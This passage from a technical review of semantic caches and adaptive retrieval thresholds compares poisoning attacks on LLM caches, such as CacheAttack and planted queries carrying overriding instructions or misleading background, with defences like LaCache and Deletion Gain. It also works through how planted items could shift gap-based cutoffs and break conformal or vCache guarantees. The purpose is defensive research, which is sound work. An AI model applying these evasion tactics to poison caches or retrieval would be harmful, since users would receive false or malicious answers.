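The 100% for salting in the table doesn't contradict this, because the two tests used different thresholds. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* changed only how the cache computed its keys. The later test also raised the threshold until it rejected 5% of valid matches, and that step alone blocks 95.5% of CacheAttack's entries. Salting adds more against Wu and colleagues' attack, raising the share blocked from 37.2% to 61.4%.

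A perplexity check refuses to store queries that a language model finds improbable. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* proposes this check but doesn't report how many attacks it stops. CacheAttack already includes low perplexity in its objective. In the tests of *LaCache*, a perplexity filter that kept 95% of harmless matches reduced CacheAttack's hit rate only from 80% to 65%. The filter reduced the hit rate of three versions of the attack of Wu and colleagues by at most 4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues set a much stricter limit and caught nearly every planted query, but on average only 22% of the queries it flagged were malicious.

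### A separate cache for each user

If users can match only their own earlier queries, an attacker's entries never reach anyone else. This stops the cross-user attacks whatever the threshold and embedding model, but it does not prevent accidental false hits between one person's queries.

Giving each user a separate cache loses most of the reuse. Wu and colleagues point out that a single user rarely asks similar questions, so the savings come mainly from sharing answers between users. Separate caches also store many near-identical entries. Both papers regard this as a basic conflict between efficiency and security, but its importance depends on the service. There is good reason to give up the savings for a trading agent, but there might not be for a public help page.

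### Checking the answer as well as the query

An attacker can word a planted query freely but has less control over the language model's answer. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the perplexity of the saved answer given the new query, assuming that a wrong answer will seem improbable. In their tests, this check gave F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.92. The check works less well for matters of opinion, where an answer that recommends an obscure brand can seem natural. *LaCache* tested it against optimised attacks, and 41 to 72% of the planted entries still got through.

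*LaCache*'s own defence compares answers with answers. When a new query matches a stored one, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache returns the saved answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough to the new ones. On the larger BGE model, the hit rates of planted entries fell as follows:

| Attack | No defence | LaCache |
|---|---|---|
| CacheAttack | 80% | 0% |
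| Wu and colleagues, direct request | 91% | 4% |
| Wu and colleagues, overriding instruction | 95% | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues, misleading background | 97% | 14% |

Harmless paraphrases still matched 93% of the time, down from 100%. The extra work reduces the cache's savings, but *LaCache* estimates that 73 to 97% remain.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. It requires that two texts more than a distance δ apart pass the check with probability at most p, and that the first 20 tokens of the two answers are at least C times as far apart as the full answers, where C is a fraction below 1. If the attacker's full answer is more than δ/C from the genuine one, the openings are more than δ apart, so the check catches the attack with probability at least 1 − p.

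The guarantee covers only false answers whose embeddings are far from the correct answer's, and a wrong date in an otherwise identical sentence may barely change the embedding. This probably explains why LaCache blocked only 36.8% of Wu and colleagues' attack in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. That test used short factual errors, while *LaCache*'s own tests included advertising, refusals and malicious links.

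An attacker who knows about the check can also delay the harmful part of the answer. *LaCache* tested planted queries that asked for the correct answer first, and 17.0% of the attempts succeeded. In 29 of the 34 successes, the correct answer came before the malicious content and often contradicted it, which might warn some readers.

### Looking for added text

*Similarity Is Not Validity* proposes a different check, Deletion Gain, which looks for the part of a stored query that the attacker added. For a stored query k and a new query q, the cache compares q with shortened versions s of k and computes

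Deletion Gain = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where E gives the embedding. Shortening an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar to the new query, so the gain is around zero or negative. Removing an attacker's addition makes the stored query more similar. In one example, a question about a date of death with a false year attached scored 0.974, and without the year it scored 0.996.

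Removing a harmless request for a brief answer also produces a gain, so the second step checks whether the removed text influenced the saved answer, for instance by supplying words that appear in it. The cache can prepare the shortened versions when it stores a query, so the check adds only about 0.02 milliseconds per match, compared with 4.4 seconds for a language model judge.

With this defence, the overall success rates of the three attacks fell to between 0.6% and 2.6%. Among attackers who knew how the defence worked, the strongest also knew the exact wording of the victim's query and succeeded against 8.7% of targets, compared with 58.7% without the defence. These results come from the defence's own developers. The method also relies on the cache storing everything the attacker wrote. If the cache key contains only the last message of a conversation, an attacker can put the steering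 text in an earlier one.

Deletion Gain also misses most accidental false hits. On the chatbot prompts, where 84.2% of matches were wrong, it rejected 30.6% of all matches and 5.3% of the valid ones. About 78% of the remaining matches would therefore still be wrong.

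## Thresholds that adapt to the query

A retrieval system can choose a separate cutoff for each query instead of using one for all queries. Suppose a search about renewing a passport returns items with cosine similarities of 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.61, and the first three are useful. A search about beekeeping returns 0.48, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.30, and the first two are useful. A fixed threshold of 0.7 returns only the useful passport results but nothing about beekeeping. Lowering it to 0.45 returns the two useful beekeeping results, but also the two useless passport results.

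Methods for setting the cutoff differ mainly in the information they need. Some use only the overall spread of a model's scores, some use the scores for the current query, and some need many examples that people have labelled relevant or irrelevant.

### Calibrating for each model or corpus

The smallest change from a universal threshold is to set one for each embedding model, as Talukder and colleagues did for program code. Their plateau method raises the threshold in small steps until another increase would exclude a pair of functions that passes their automatic compatibility checks.

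The method uses compatibility checks in place of hand-labelled examples, but most collections of text have no comparable checks. Of the 4,815 pairs that reached the calibrated thresholds across the eight models, only 128 (2.7%) passed the checks.

Požarnik Vavken and colleagues set their cutoffs using only the stored vectors. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two foods in their database was about 0.613, and their strictest cutoff was one standard deviation lower, at 0.539. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 16% of all pairs are at least that close. A query that resembled a typical food description would match around 5,000 of the 32,000 foods, unless the system first narrowed the search to one food group. A cutoff based on the spread of a whole corpus can exclude clearly unrelated items, but one standard deviation is far too loose to pick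 out a few good matches. The researchers also chose the best cutoff on the same questions they used to report its accuracy, so the reported accuracy is slightly higher than it would be on new questions.

Both methods still apply one number to every query, so neither would help with the passport and beekeeping searches.

### Cutting at the largest gap

In both searches, the scores drop sharply where the useful results end. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, turned this into a rule called Adaptive-k. The system sorts the scores from highest to lowest, s₁ to s_n, and returns the first k items, where k is the position i with the largest drop

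sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁

The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and adds a search whose scores decline gradually:

| Search | Scores | Returned at 0.7 | Largest gap | Returned by the gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61 | First 3 | 0.18, after the 3rd | First 3 |
| Beekeeping | 0.48, 0.47, 0.31, 0.30 | None | 0.16, after the 2nd | First 2 |
| Gradual decline | 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68, 0.65, 0.64, 0.62 | First 3 | 0.03, after the 5th | First 5 |

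The rule gets both of the original searches right. The usual training loss lets each query have its own scale, but this doesn't affect the rule, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves the gaps unchanged. For the same reason, the rule cannot detect a query with no good answers. If the corpus had nothing useful about beekeeping, the system would still return two items.

On the gradual list, the position of the cut is close to arbitrary because the largest gap is only 0.01 wider than several others. If the top score were 0.76 instead of 0.74, the first gap would be 0.04 and the system would return one item instead of five.

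Taguchi and colleagues ignore gaps in the lowest 10% of the list, where a single very poor match could otherwise cause the system to return nearly everything. They also include the next five items after the cut in case it falls too early.

They tested the rule on HoloBench, whose questions ask for lists or totals and so need many passages. Each question came with 100,000 tokens of text, and the researchers varied how much of it was relevant. The table gives the share of the relevant text that each method retrieved with BGE embeddings:

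| Method | 5,000 relevant tokens | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap rule | 75.7% | 68.5% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Top 5,000 tokens | 51.9% | 31.8% | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| Top 25,000 tokens | 78.5% | 78.2% | 68.1% | 39.6% |
| Top 50,000 tokens | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 76.9% |

The gap rule found about 70% of the relevant text however much there was, while the share found by retrieving smaller fixed amounts fell steeply as the amount of relevant text grew. Always retrieving 25,000 tokens did better than the rule in three of the four columns, and always retrieving 50,000 did better in all four. The rule's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing in advance how much to retrieve.

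For questions with a single short answer, the rule made little difference. On HotpotQA, it found 70.8% of the relevant passages with an average input of 954 tokens, compared with 69.3% for a fixed budget of about 1,000 tokens. Each passage was up to about 100 tokens long, so the five extra passages could make up half of what the system retrieved.

The choice of embedding model mattered much more. When Taguchi and colleagues replaced BGE with a GTE model, the share of relevant passages found fell from 70.8% to 5.5% on HotpotQA and from 27.2% to 2.9% on Natural Questions. GTE did better than BGE on HoloBench, and Taguchi and colleagues could not identify the cause. A competing method that starts from a fixed 5,000 tokens also did much worse with GTE on the short-answer questions, so part of the problem was probably poor ranking rather than the position of the gap.

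*ViSAR* (Mialland, Plantevit and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the gap rule, without the five extra items, on questions about long documents. The system had to choose which pages to show to a model that reads images. The tests used three embedding models that represent each page by many vectors, and two sets of questions, with each question needing about two pages on average. With no limit on the number of pages, the gap rule returned a median of two to four pages but a mean of 15 to 39. The largest gap was usually near the top of the list, but for a minority of questions it was so far down that the system returned much of the document.

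A limit on the number of results solves most of this problem. With a limit of ten pages, the rule returned about five on average, and answer accuracy was between 1.6 points lower and 1.8 points higher than when the system always returned ten. Some of the losses were statistically significant. Clustering the scores and cutting at the largest gap between clusters was no more reliable and returned more pages.

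Mialland and colleagues' own method also compares the candidate pages with one another, looking for a set of pages that share content related to the query and have little in common with the rest. In 60 combinations of models, question sets and page limits, it never did significantly worse than always returning the maximum number of pages, and it did significantly better in 27. These results come from the method's developers, but they suggest that the scores alone omit useful information. *AdaGATE* (2026) similarly criticizes Adaptive-k for not checking whether evidence is missing when a question takes several steps to answer. The first two results may not contain everything the user needs, even if the scores drop sharply after them.

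### Comparing scores with those of irrelevant items

The gap rule uses only one pair of neighbouring scores. Statistical methods instead use the whole list to estimate how many relevant and irrelevant items lie above each possible cutoff. *Where to Stop Reading a Ranked List?* (Arampatzis, Kamps and Robertson, 2009) develops one for legal searches, where lawyers charge by the hour to read the results.

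They assume that the scores of relevant items follow a normal distribution and those of irrelevant items an exponential one, which is highest at the bottom of the range and falls away steadily. A fitting procedure starts from random values and adjusts the two curves, and the share of items under each, until together they match the observed scores. It needs no labelled examples. If the list has n items and the fit implies that R of them are relevant, the expected numbers above a score s are

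relevant: R × P(a relevant item scores above s)

irrelevant: (n − R) × P(an irrelevant item scores above s)

The system can then estimate F1, which balances finding all the relevant items against returning only relevant ones, and cut where it is highest:

F1 = 2 × (relevant items returned) / (all items returned + R)

Suppose the fit for a list of 1,000 items gives 20 relevant ones with a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The scores of the other 980 start at 0.30 and average 0.37. Three possible cutoffs give these estimates:

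| Cutoff | Relevant items above it | Irrelevant items above it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.63 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.60 |

The best cutoff is about 0.63. If the list had ten times as many irrelevant items, the cutoff would rise to about 0.69, so the method adjusts automatically as the collection grows. As *Score Distributions in Information Retrieval* points out, no single threshold suits every measure of success, and someone who must find every relevant document would choose a lower threshold than the one that maximizes F1.

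Arampatzis and colleagues improved on earlier versions of this model by restricting both curves to the range of scores that can occur. On legal searches from a 2008 research competition, this raised the average F1 from 0.074 to 0.136. The median of the 23 entries was 0.097 and the best was 0.185. These values are low, partly because the underlying rankings were poor. Even a cutoff based on the official estimate of how many documents were relevant would have reached only 0.171 with the same rankings.

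The method can fail at the top of the list. An exponential curve has a longer tail than a normal one, so at very high scores the estimated probability of relevance can fall as the score rises. With the improved model, this happened somewhere in the list for 53 to 66% of the searches. It usually affected only the first few dozen or few hundred results, which made little difference when thousands of documents were relevant. But for one search, the best-fitting curves classified all the highest-scoring documents as irrelevant. Arampatzis and colleagues suggest rejecting any fit in which relevant items have a lower average score than irrelevant ones.

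These tests used a keyword search engine and lists of up to 100,000 results. An embedding system that fetches 20 or 100 candidates has far fewer scores to fit, with perhaps only one or two from relevant items, so the estimates would be much less stable.

*Surprise* (Bahri, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to embedding search, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough point approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A system can fit this distribution to a query's ranked scores and use it to convert them to a scale comparable across queries, without assuming a particular shape for the whole score distribution.

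### Learning what a score means for each query

If a developer has labelled examples, a model can learn how to interpret scores from the query itself. Rossi and colleagues call their version the Cosine Adapter. A small neural network reads the query's embedding and produces numbers a, b and k, which convert each item's cosine similarity c into a probability that the item is relevant. For a positive cosine,

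probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a cᵏ + b))

The system then applies the same probability threshold to every query and returns the items that reach it. With k = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the equivalent cosine cutoff is −b/a. For example, the network might output a = 20 and b = −14 for the passport search, giving a cutoff of 0.70, and a = 20 and b = −8 for the beekeeping search, giving a cutoff of 0.40. A cosine of 0.47 would then mean a probability of 80% for beekeeping but only 1% for passports.

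Rossi and colleagues trained the adapter on pairs of queries and items with a loss that penalises wrong probabilities, so the adapter has to learn one scale for all queries. Training doesn't change the embeddings, so a company can add the adapter to an existing system but needs to train a new one for each embedding model and dataset.

On MS MARCO, they took the top 1,000 passages for each of 6,980 queries and set every method's threshold to keep 95% of the relevant passages that the search had found:

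| Method | Results removed | Average number left per query |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the cosine | 64.9% | 351 |
| One threshold on the cosine divided by the query's best cosine | 78.9% | 211 |
| Cosine Adapter | 84.9% | 151 |

With a plain cosine threshold, many queries kept all 1,000 results or none. The adapter spread the number of results kept per query more evenly, but dividing each score by the query's best score, which takes no training, achieved most of that improvement. When the search returned only ten passages, dividing by the best score removed 25.1% of the results and the adapter removed about 20%, with the same share of relevant passages kept. The adapter is therefore most useful for long candidate lists.

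The benefit was clearer in product search at Walmart. Human reviewers judged ten products for each of 1,000 queries, and 49.2% of the products were exact matches. Filtering by cosine raised this share to 52.2%, dividing by the best score raised it to 58.7%, and the adapter raised it to 62.3%. All three methods again kept 95% of the exact matches. In a live test with a more cautious threshold, the share of exact matches in the top ten rose by 4.0% for searches whose results had changed. Orders and sales did not change measurably.

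The relevant items that the adapter removed tended to belong to queries with rare words, unfamiliar brand names, numbers or spelling mistakes. The embeddings of such queries probably don't capture what the user wants very well, and the adapter has no other information to use.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes a newer learned method that takes the cosine similarities of all the passages for a query and sets a lower and an upper limit. It keeps the passages whose scores fall between the two, so it can discard the highest-scoring passages as well as the lowest. The researchers also tried having the model decide on each passage separately, but the model then learned to include nearly all of them.

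### Moving the cutoff with planted items

All these approaches except the calibration methods and the Cosine Adapter set the cutoff from the scores of the items retrieved for the query, and an attacker may have planted some of those items. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that a specially written passage could create a large gap and mislead their rule, but they did not test this. A search of preprints found no experiments that attack adaptive cutoffs, so the rest of this section is based on analysis of the rules, not on measured attacks.

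For planted items to cut off all the genuine results under the gap rule, they must score above the best genuine item by more than the largest gap between genuine items. If p is the lowest planted score, g the best genuine score and D the largest genuine gap, the condition is

p − g > D

The planted items must also be close enough together that no larger gap opens between them. Applied to the earlier searches, with one planted item each, the rule gives these results:

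| Search | Planted item's score | Largest gap afterwards | Returned by the gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 0.65 | 0.17, below the planted item | Only the planted item |
| Gradual decline | 0.78 | 0.04, below the planted item | Only the planted item |
| Passport | 0.99 | 0.18, below the third genuine item | The planted item and three genuine ones |
| Passport | 0.72 | 0.10, below the planted item | Three genuine items and the planted one |

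In the beekeeping search, one planted item removes both useful results, although its score of 0.65 would not have passed the fixed threshold of 0.7. The same attack fails on the passport search because the planted item would need a cosine above 0.83 + 0.18 = 1.01, which is impossible. A planted item can still join the genuine passport results, without removing any, if it scores above 0.71, the middle of the largest gap. The gap rule is therefore weakest when the genuine matches are poor or the scores decline gradually. Queries with poor matches are also the easiest to attack under top-k retrieval, but a single planted item can displace only one genuine result there.

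Under the dot product, an attacker can create a much larger gap. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's Hopalong Cassidy test on Contriever-MS, the best genuine passage scored 1.97, and the planted passage scored 2.32 higher. No gap among the genuine passages could be that large unless one of them scored below −0.35. On E5, which uses cosine similarity, the planted passage led by only 0.07, which would move the cut only if all the gaps between genuine scores were smaller.

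The five extra items that Adaptive-k retrieves give some protection, and in the beekeeping search they would recover both useful results. An attacker can get around this by planting six items, one scoring 0.70 and five scoring about 0.50. The largest gap then falls just below the first planted item, at 0.20, and the other five planted items fill the extra places ahead of the genuine results at 0.48 and 0.47. The attacker would need to know roughly what the genuine items score, which is difficult without access to the corpus or the search results. Questions that need dozens of passages are easier to disrupt, because five extra items can restore only a small part of what the cut removes.

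An attacker could realistically plant six items for one query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* tested a hybrid search on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers. Five documents written for a particular query reduced a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.183, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The experiment did not test an adaptive cutoff, but it shows that a handful of planted documents can outrank genuine ones.

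Dividing each score by the query's best score is easier to attack than the gap rule. Suppose the system keeps every item that scores at least 90% of the best score. In the passport search, the cutoff is normally 0.75, and all three useful items pass. A planted item with a score of 0.95 raises the cutoff to 0.855 and removes all three.

Methods that fit curves to the whole list of scores should be harder to manipulate when the list is long, because a few planted items hardly change the distribution of 100,000 scores. The planted items would probably still pass the cutoff, since these methods use high scores as evidence of relevance. With a short list, a few high planted scores could pull the curve for relevant items upwards and leave genuine items below the cutoff.

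A planted item cannot move the Cosine Adapter's cutoff, because the cutoff depends only on the query. Under the example cutoffs, a planted item with a score of 0.65 would enter the beekeeping results, but both genuine items would stay. An attacker who has a copy of the adapter can calculate the cutoff for any likely query and write a passage to exceed it, just as with a fixed threshold. Calibration from a whole corpus is also hard to shift, since a few planted items barely change the average distance between items. The plateau method is easier to shift because its threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring compatible pair. If an attacker could add one pair that passed the compatibility checks despite a very low similarity, the threshold would fall for every search.

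## Thresholds with a limit on the error rate

Most adaptive cutoffs do not guarantee a limit on the rate of wrong matches. Some methods have the operator set this limit, δ, first, and then look for thresholds that meet it. For example, the operator of a semantic cache might decide that at most 1% of queries may receive a wrong saved answer.

### A record for each saved answer

vCache, which Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no overall threshold. It learns separately for each stored query how similar a new one has to be, in a procedure that Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) summarise in *MVR-cache*. Whenever the cache calls the language model instead of returning the nearest stored query's answer, it checks whether the fresh answer agrees with the saved one. It adds the result to the stored query's record, together with the similarity s, and fits an S-shaped curve to the record:

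P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which half the matches are correct, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A curve fitted to a few observations may be far too optimistic. vCache therefore considers all the curves that fit the record at some confidence level 1 − ε and takes the least favourable one. It multiplies that curve's value by 1 − ε, because the true curve could lie outside the range. The result, α, is a cautious estimate of the probability that the saved answer is correct. The cache returns the saved answer with probability

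δ / (1 − α)

or always, if this is 1 or more. Otherwise it calls the model. It tries several confidence levels and uses the one that allows the most reuse.

This rule leads directly to the guarantee. If the true probability of a correct match is p, the probability that the user receives a wrong saved answer is

(1 − p) × δ / (1 − α)

which is at most δ whenever α is no higher than p. A fresh answer from the model counts as correct by definition.

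Suppose one stored query has seven observations. The saved answer was correct at similarities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, and wrong at 0.94, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. vCache also adds two artificial observations to every record, a wrong match at 0 and a correct one at 1, according to Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. The best-fitting curve then has t = 0.93 and γ of about 64. If we keep the steepness fixed to simplify the calculation, t could be as high as 0.96 at the 95% level. With a limit of 2%, this gives:

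| Similarity of the new query | Fitted probability of a correct match | Reuse if the fit were exact | Cautious probability α | Actual reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.9% | 95% | 82.9% | 11.7% |
| 0.97 | 92.8% | 28% | 62.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.93 | 50.0% | 4% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

At a similarity of 0.99, the allowance for uncertainty cuts reuse from 95% to about 12%. If the fitted curve is right, only 0.25% of queries at that similarity receive a wrong answer, an eighth of the operator's limit. With a hundred times as many observations in the same proportions, reuse would rise to around 65%.

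The guarantee depends on two assumptions that Cui and colleagues state: the true relationship has the shape of the fitted curve, and the queries are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled past cases to set one threshold for the whole cache. Its guarantee comes from counting ranks, so it makes no assumption about the shape of a curve.

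Suppose a developer has n past queries whose nearest saved answer was wrong, and wants new wrong matches to pass with a probability of at most a. The developer sorts the n similarity scores from highest to lowest, computes

j = a(n + 1), rounded down

and accepts only matches that score above the j-th highest. With 19 wrong matches and a tolerated rate of 10%, j is 2. If the two highest scores are 0.96 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.93.

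This works because the next wrong match, if it resembles the 19 past ones, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined list. It passes the threshold only if it takes first or second place, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information.

Stricter limits need more data. For a rate of 5%, j is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.96. For 1%, j is zero, so 19 cases are too few to set a threshold, and the developer needs at least 99. The 10% limit applies to the average error rate across the samples the developer might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is about a one in twelve chance that the threshold set for 10% will accept more than 20% of wrong matches.

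A related method, conformal risk control, limits the share of all queries that receive a wrong answer. It takes n labelled queries of every kind and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

where e is the number of those queries that the cache would have answered wrongly. With 999 queries and a limit of 1%, the threshold may allow up to nine errors.

### Results on five streams of queries

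Cui and colleagues applied conformal risk control to a semantic cache and compared it with vCache and with fixed thresholds. They used three datasets that come with vCache: chatbot prompts and their paraphrases, classification tasks, and web searches. They replayed the test portions, which contained 51,037, 36,000 and 120,000 queries, in five random orders. They also used two streams whose content changed over time, one with the classification tasks sorted by class and the other with a mix of several datasets.

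The conformal method sent the first 10% of each stream to the language model to collect labels, then kept its threshold unchanged. The table gives the share of queries answered from the cache with a limit of 1%. "Over" means that the method exceeded the limit in at least one run:

| Stream | Fixed threshold of 0.97 | Conformal | vCache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 65.6% (over) | 3.6% | 16.4% |
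| Classification | 15.9% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
| Web searches | 23.2% (over) | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Classification, sorted | 16.3% | 61.8% (over) | 38.9% |
| Mixed datasets | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% |

A fixed threshold of 0.97 was too loose for two of the streams and very strict for the mixed one. On the chatbot prompts, the error rate exceeded a limit of 2% even with a threshold of 0.99. Cui and colleagues also tuned a fixed threshold for each of the three datasets on a separate fifth of the queries, but the error rate exceeded the limit in all nine combinations of dataset and limit. The test streams were four times as long as the tuning streams, so cache growth may be part of the reason.

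vCache stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 combinations of stream and limit. The exception was the sorted stream with a limit of 2%, where its error rate reached 1.43 times the limit in the worst run. It doesn't always answer more queries than a safe fixed threshold. On the classification tasks, it answered fewer than the 0.97 threshold with a limit of 0.5% (9.8% against 15.9%) and about twice as many with a limit of 2%. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't have to know in advance which fixed threshold would be safe.

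The limit applies to the error rate across all queries, including those the cache doesn't answer, so the error rate among saved answers can be much higher. On the web searches, vCache gave wrong saved answers to 0.41% of queries, well within the 1% limit. But it answered only 3.5% of queries from the cache, so about 12% of those answers were wrong. On the chatbot prompts, by the same calculation, less than 1% of the saved answers were wrong.

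#### When the stream changes

On the sorted stream, the conformal threshold had a limit of 1%, but between 11.4% and 12.5% of all queries received a wrong answer. The first tenth of the stream contained only some of the classes, and a threshold that was safe for those was far too low for the rest. On the three shuffled datasets, where early queries resemble later ones, the same method never exceeded its limit.

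A growing cache also violates exchangeability, even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions. The results on shuffled data suggest that this growth matters less than a change of subject, at least for streams of this length.

#### The unused part of the limit

On the shuffled streams, vCache's actual error rate was only 12 to 55% of the limit. One cause is the allowance for uncertainty, as the worked example showed. Another is that vCache returns nothing from an entry with fewer than four observations. Most questions are too rare to collect that many, and 33 to 64% of vCache's decisions involved an entry with too few.

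Cui and colleagues developed Surplus, a cache that pools observations from queries known to be paraphrases. It estimates the risk of each match, groups matches by risk, and allows reuse in the safest groups first, stopping when the estimated errors approach the limit for the whole stream. vCache, by contrast, applies the limit to each query separately, so very safe matches cannot offset slightly riskier ones.

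Surplus also audits its cache continuously by sending a random fifth of the queries it could answer from the cache to the language model instead. It answers four such queries from the cache for each one it audits, so if the audits have found three wrong saved answers, the cache has probably served about twelve. This estimate is correct on average whatever order the queries arrive in, because Surplus chooses which ones to audit at random. When the estimated errors exceed the limit, Surplus reuses saved answers less often.

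It kept the error rate within the limit in all 15 combinations. With a limit of 1%, it answered 25.5% of the chatbot prompts and 6.9% of the web searches from the cache, compared with 16.4% and 3.5% for vCache. vCache did slightly better on the sorted stream, with 38.9% against 36.4%. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they used another group's datasets, and their version of vCache made the same decisions as the official code on every query in a stream used to compare the two.

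#### Better similarity scores and a second opinion

MVR-cache keeps vCache's decision rule but changes the similarity score. Noshad and colleagues give the example of two reviews of the same type of crime drama, one positive and one negative. Their overall embeddings are close, but a question about the reviewer's opinion needs a different answer for each. MVR-cache trains a small model to split each prompt into segments, which it embeds separately. For every segment of one prompt, it finds the most similar segment of the other, then averages the similarity scores. It repeats this in the opposite direction because a short prompt may match part of a long one perfectly while the rest of the long one has no counterpart.

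Noshad and colleagues report up to 37% more cache hits with the same guarantee (their introduction gives 25%). Cui and colleagues tested the MVR-cache code on two datasets, with three error-rate limits for each. It answered 34% more queries than vCache in one of the six tests, but only 2 to 5% more in the other five. A better similarity score still leaves too few observations for each entry.

Singh, Wang and colleagues presented Krites in 2026. When a match scores too low for immediate reuse, Krites gives the user a fresh answer, and a second language model later judges whether the saved one would have been acceptable, so the user doesn't wait for the check. If the model approves the saved answer, the cache can reuse it for later queries. Krites has no built-in error limit, so Cui and colleagues tuned its thresholds to meet one. It stayed within the limit in 6 of 15 combinations, even though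 they replaced the second model with the datasets' own labels, which made every verdict correct by the test's standard. The errors must therefore have come from queries that the cache matched by similarity without a verdict on that particular match.

### What counts as a correct answer

All these limits depend on who or what decides which matches are correct. With a 1% limit, vCache answered 16.4% of the chatbot prompts when correctness was based on the dataset's labels. That share fell to between 6.6 and 6.7% when a small language model judged the answers, and to 3.0% when a larger one did. The larger model accepted fewer reuses, which made the same limit stricter. Cui and colleagues also found that human reviewers applied a stricter standard to the web searches than the one reflected in the dataset's labels.

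In normal use, vCache compares the saved answer with the language model's fresh one, so it can only measure agreement with the model. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents reuse earlier reasoning, tested a cache built on the same principle. The study's questions require several facts from a changing knowledge base, and five fairly small open models often got them wrong. The cache's answers stayed in agreement with the models', but 62 to 92% of its hits were wrong.

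Without a cache, the models' error rates on these questions ranged from 62.1 to 92.4%, so the cache seems to have passed on the models' mistakes without adding many of its own. Zhou and colleagues point out that their version stores unverified answers and therefore inherits the model's accuracy. They also reconstructed vCache themselves, with MiniLM embeddings, instead of using the official code. The experiment illustrates what the guarantee covers, but it doesn't show that vCache would be wrong this often with a stronger model or easier questions.

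Answers can also become wrong after the cache has learned to trust them. Zhou and colleagues analysed agent memories that gain a point for each success and lose one for each failure. Suppose a memory used to fail 5% of the time and, after a fact changes, fails 25% of the time. Successes still outnumber failures, so the score keeps rising. They show that a failure should count about seven times as much as a success here:

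ln(0.25 / 0.05) / ln(0.95 / 0.75) = 1.609 / 0.236 = 6.8

With a cap on the score and weights of seven to one, the system detects the change after about 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than with equal weights. In the paper's experiments, most changes made a memory wrong more than half the time, and equal weights do less badly in such cases.

vCache's records could cause a similar delay, because the curve is fitted to old observations as well as new ones. The formula for reuse adds another problem. Once α reaches 1 − δ, the cache always returns the saved answer, so it no longer collects observations at that similarity and cannot discover that the answer has gone out of date. Surplus avoids this by continuing to audit a fifth of its safest matches.

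### Why the guarantees do not cover attackers

The guarantees assume that future queries resemble past ones, and an attacker can choose queries that do not.

In the conformal example, the threshold of 0.93 works because a new wrong match is assumed to be equally likely to have any of 20 ranks. An attacker breaks this assumption by revising a planted query until it scores as high as possible against the target, so it ranks first far more often than one time in 20. Collecting more ordinary cases would make the threshold more accurate for ordinary traffic but would not restore the assumption. If the developer added known attacks to the calibration data, the guarantee would cover new attacks only if they resembled the old ones.

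vCache has some protection that a fixed threshold lacks. A newly planted entry cannot answer anyone until it has at least four observations. Every clean query that goes to the language model also adds evidence against the planted answer, provided the fresh answer disagrees with it. But an attacker can supply observations too. If they send close variants of their own planted query, the model may give the same false answer each time, and the cache records these as correct matches. The curve then describes the attacker's queries, while the cache uses it to decide about other people's. This follows from the way vCache keeps its records, and it would take an experiment to find out how many such queries an attacker would need.

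A limit on the average error rate also doesn't control who receives the errors. Suppose a cache handles 100,000 queries and may answer 1% of them, or 1,000, wrongly. If 500 queries concern one company's product, an attacker could give a false answer to every one, and the overall error rate would be only 0.5%. Surplus's audits would count these errors correctly even if the attacker chose the order of the queries, but Surplus would not reduce reuse as long as the overall rate stayed under the limit.

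vCache's limit is harder to exploit in this way, because it applies to each stored query at each level of similarity. If its assumptions held, an entry that answered every question about the product falsely would break the limit. Even then, the errors within one entry could fall on the same few users, whose wording differs from everyone else's in a way that the similarity score does not capture.

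Part of the difficulty is that an embedding can lose the detail that distinguishes a planted query from an honest one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* uses a standard result from information theory, that processing data cannot add information to it, to show that no rule based on the two embeddings alone can recover this detail once it is lost. The researchers trained a classifier on pairs of embeddings and allowed it to reject 5% of valid matches. It blocked 61.5% of planted queries of a type it had not seen in training, and 76.3% when it also had the embedding of the saved answer. A classifier that used the signals from their Deletion Gain defence, which also draws on the stored text, blocked 96.7%. The limit on embeddings doesn't apply to vCache in quite the same way, because its records contain the results of earlier comparisons between answers.

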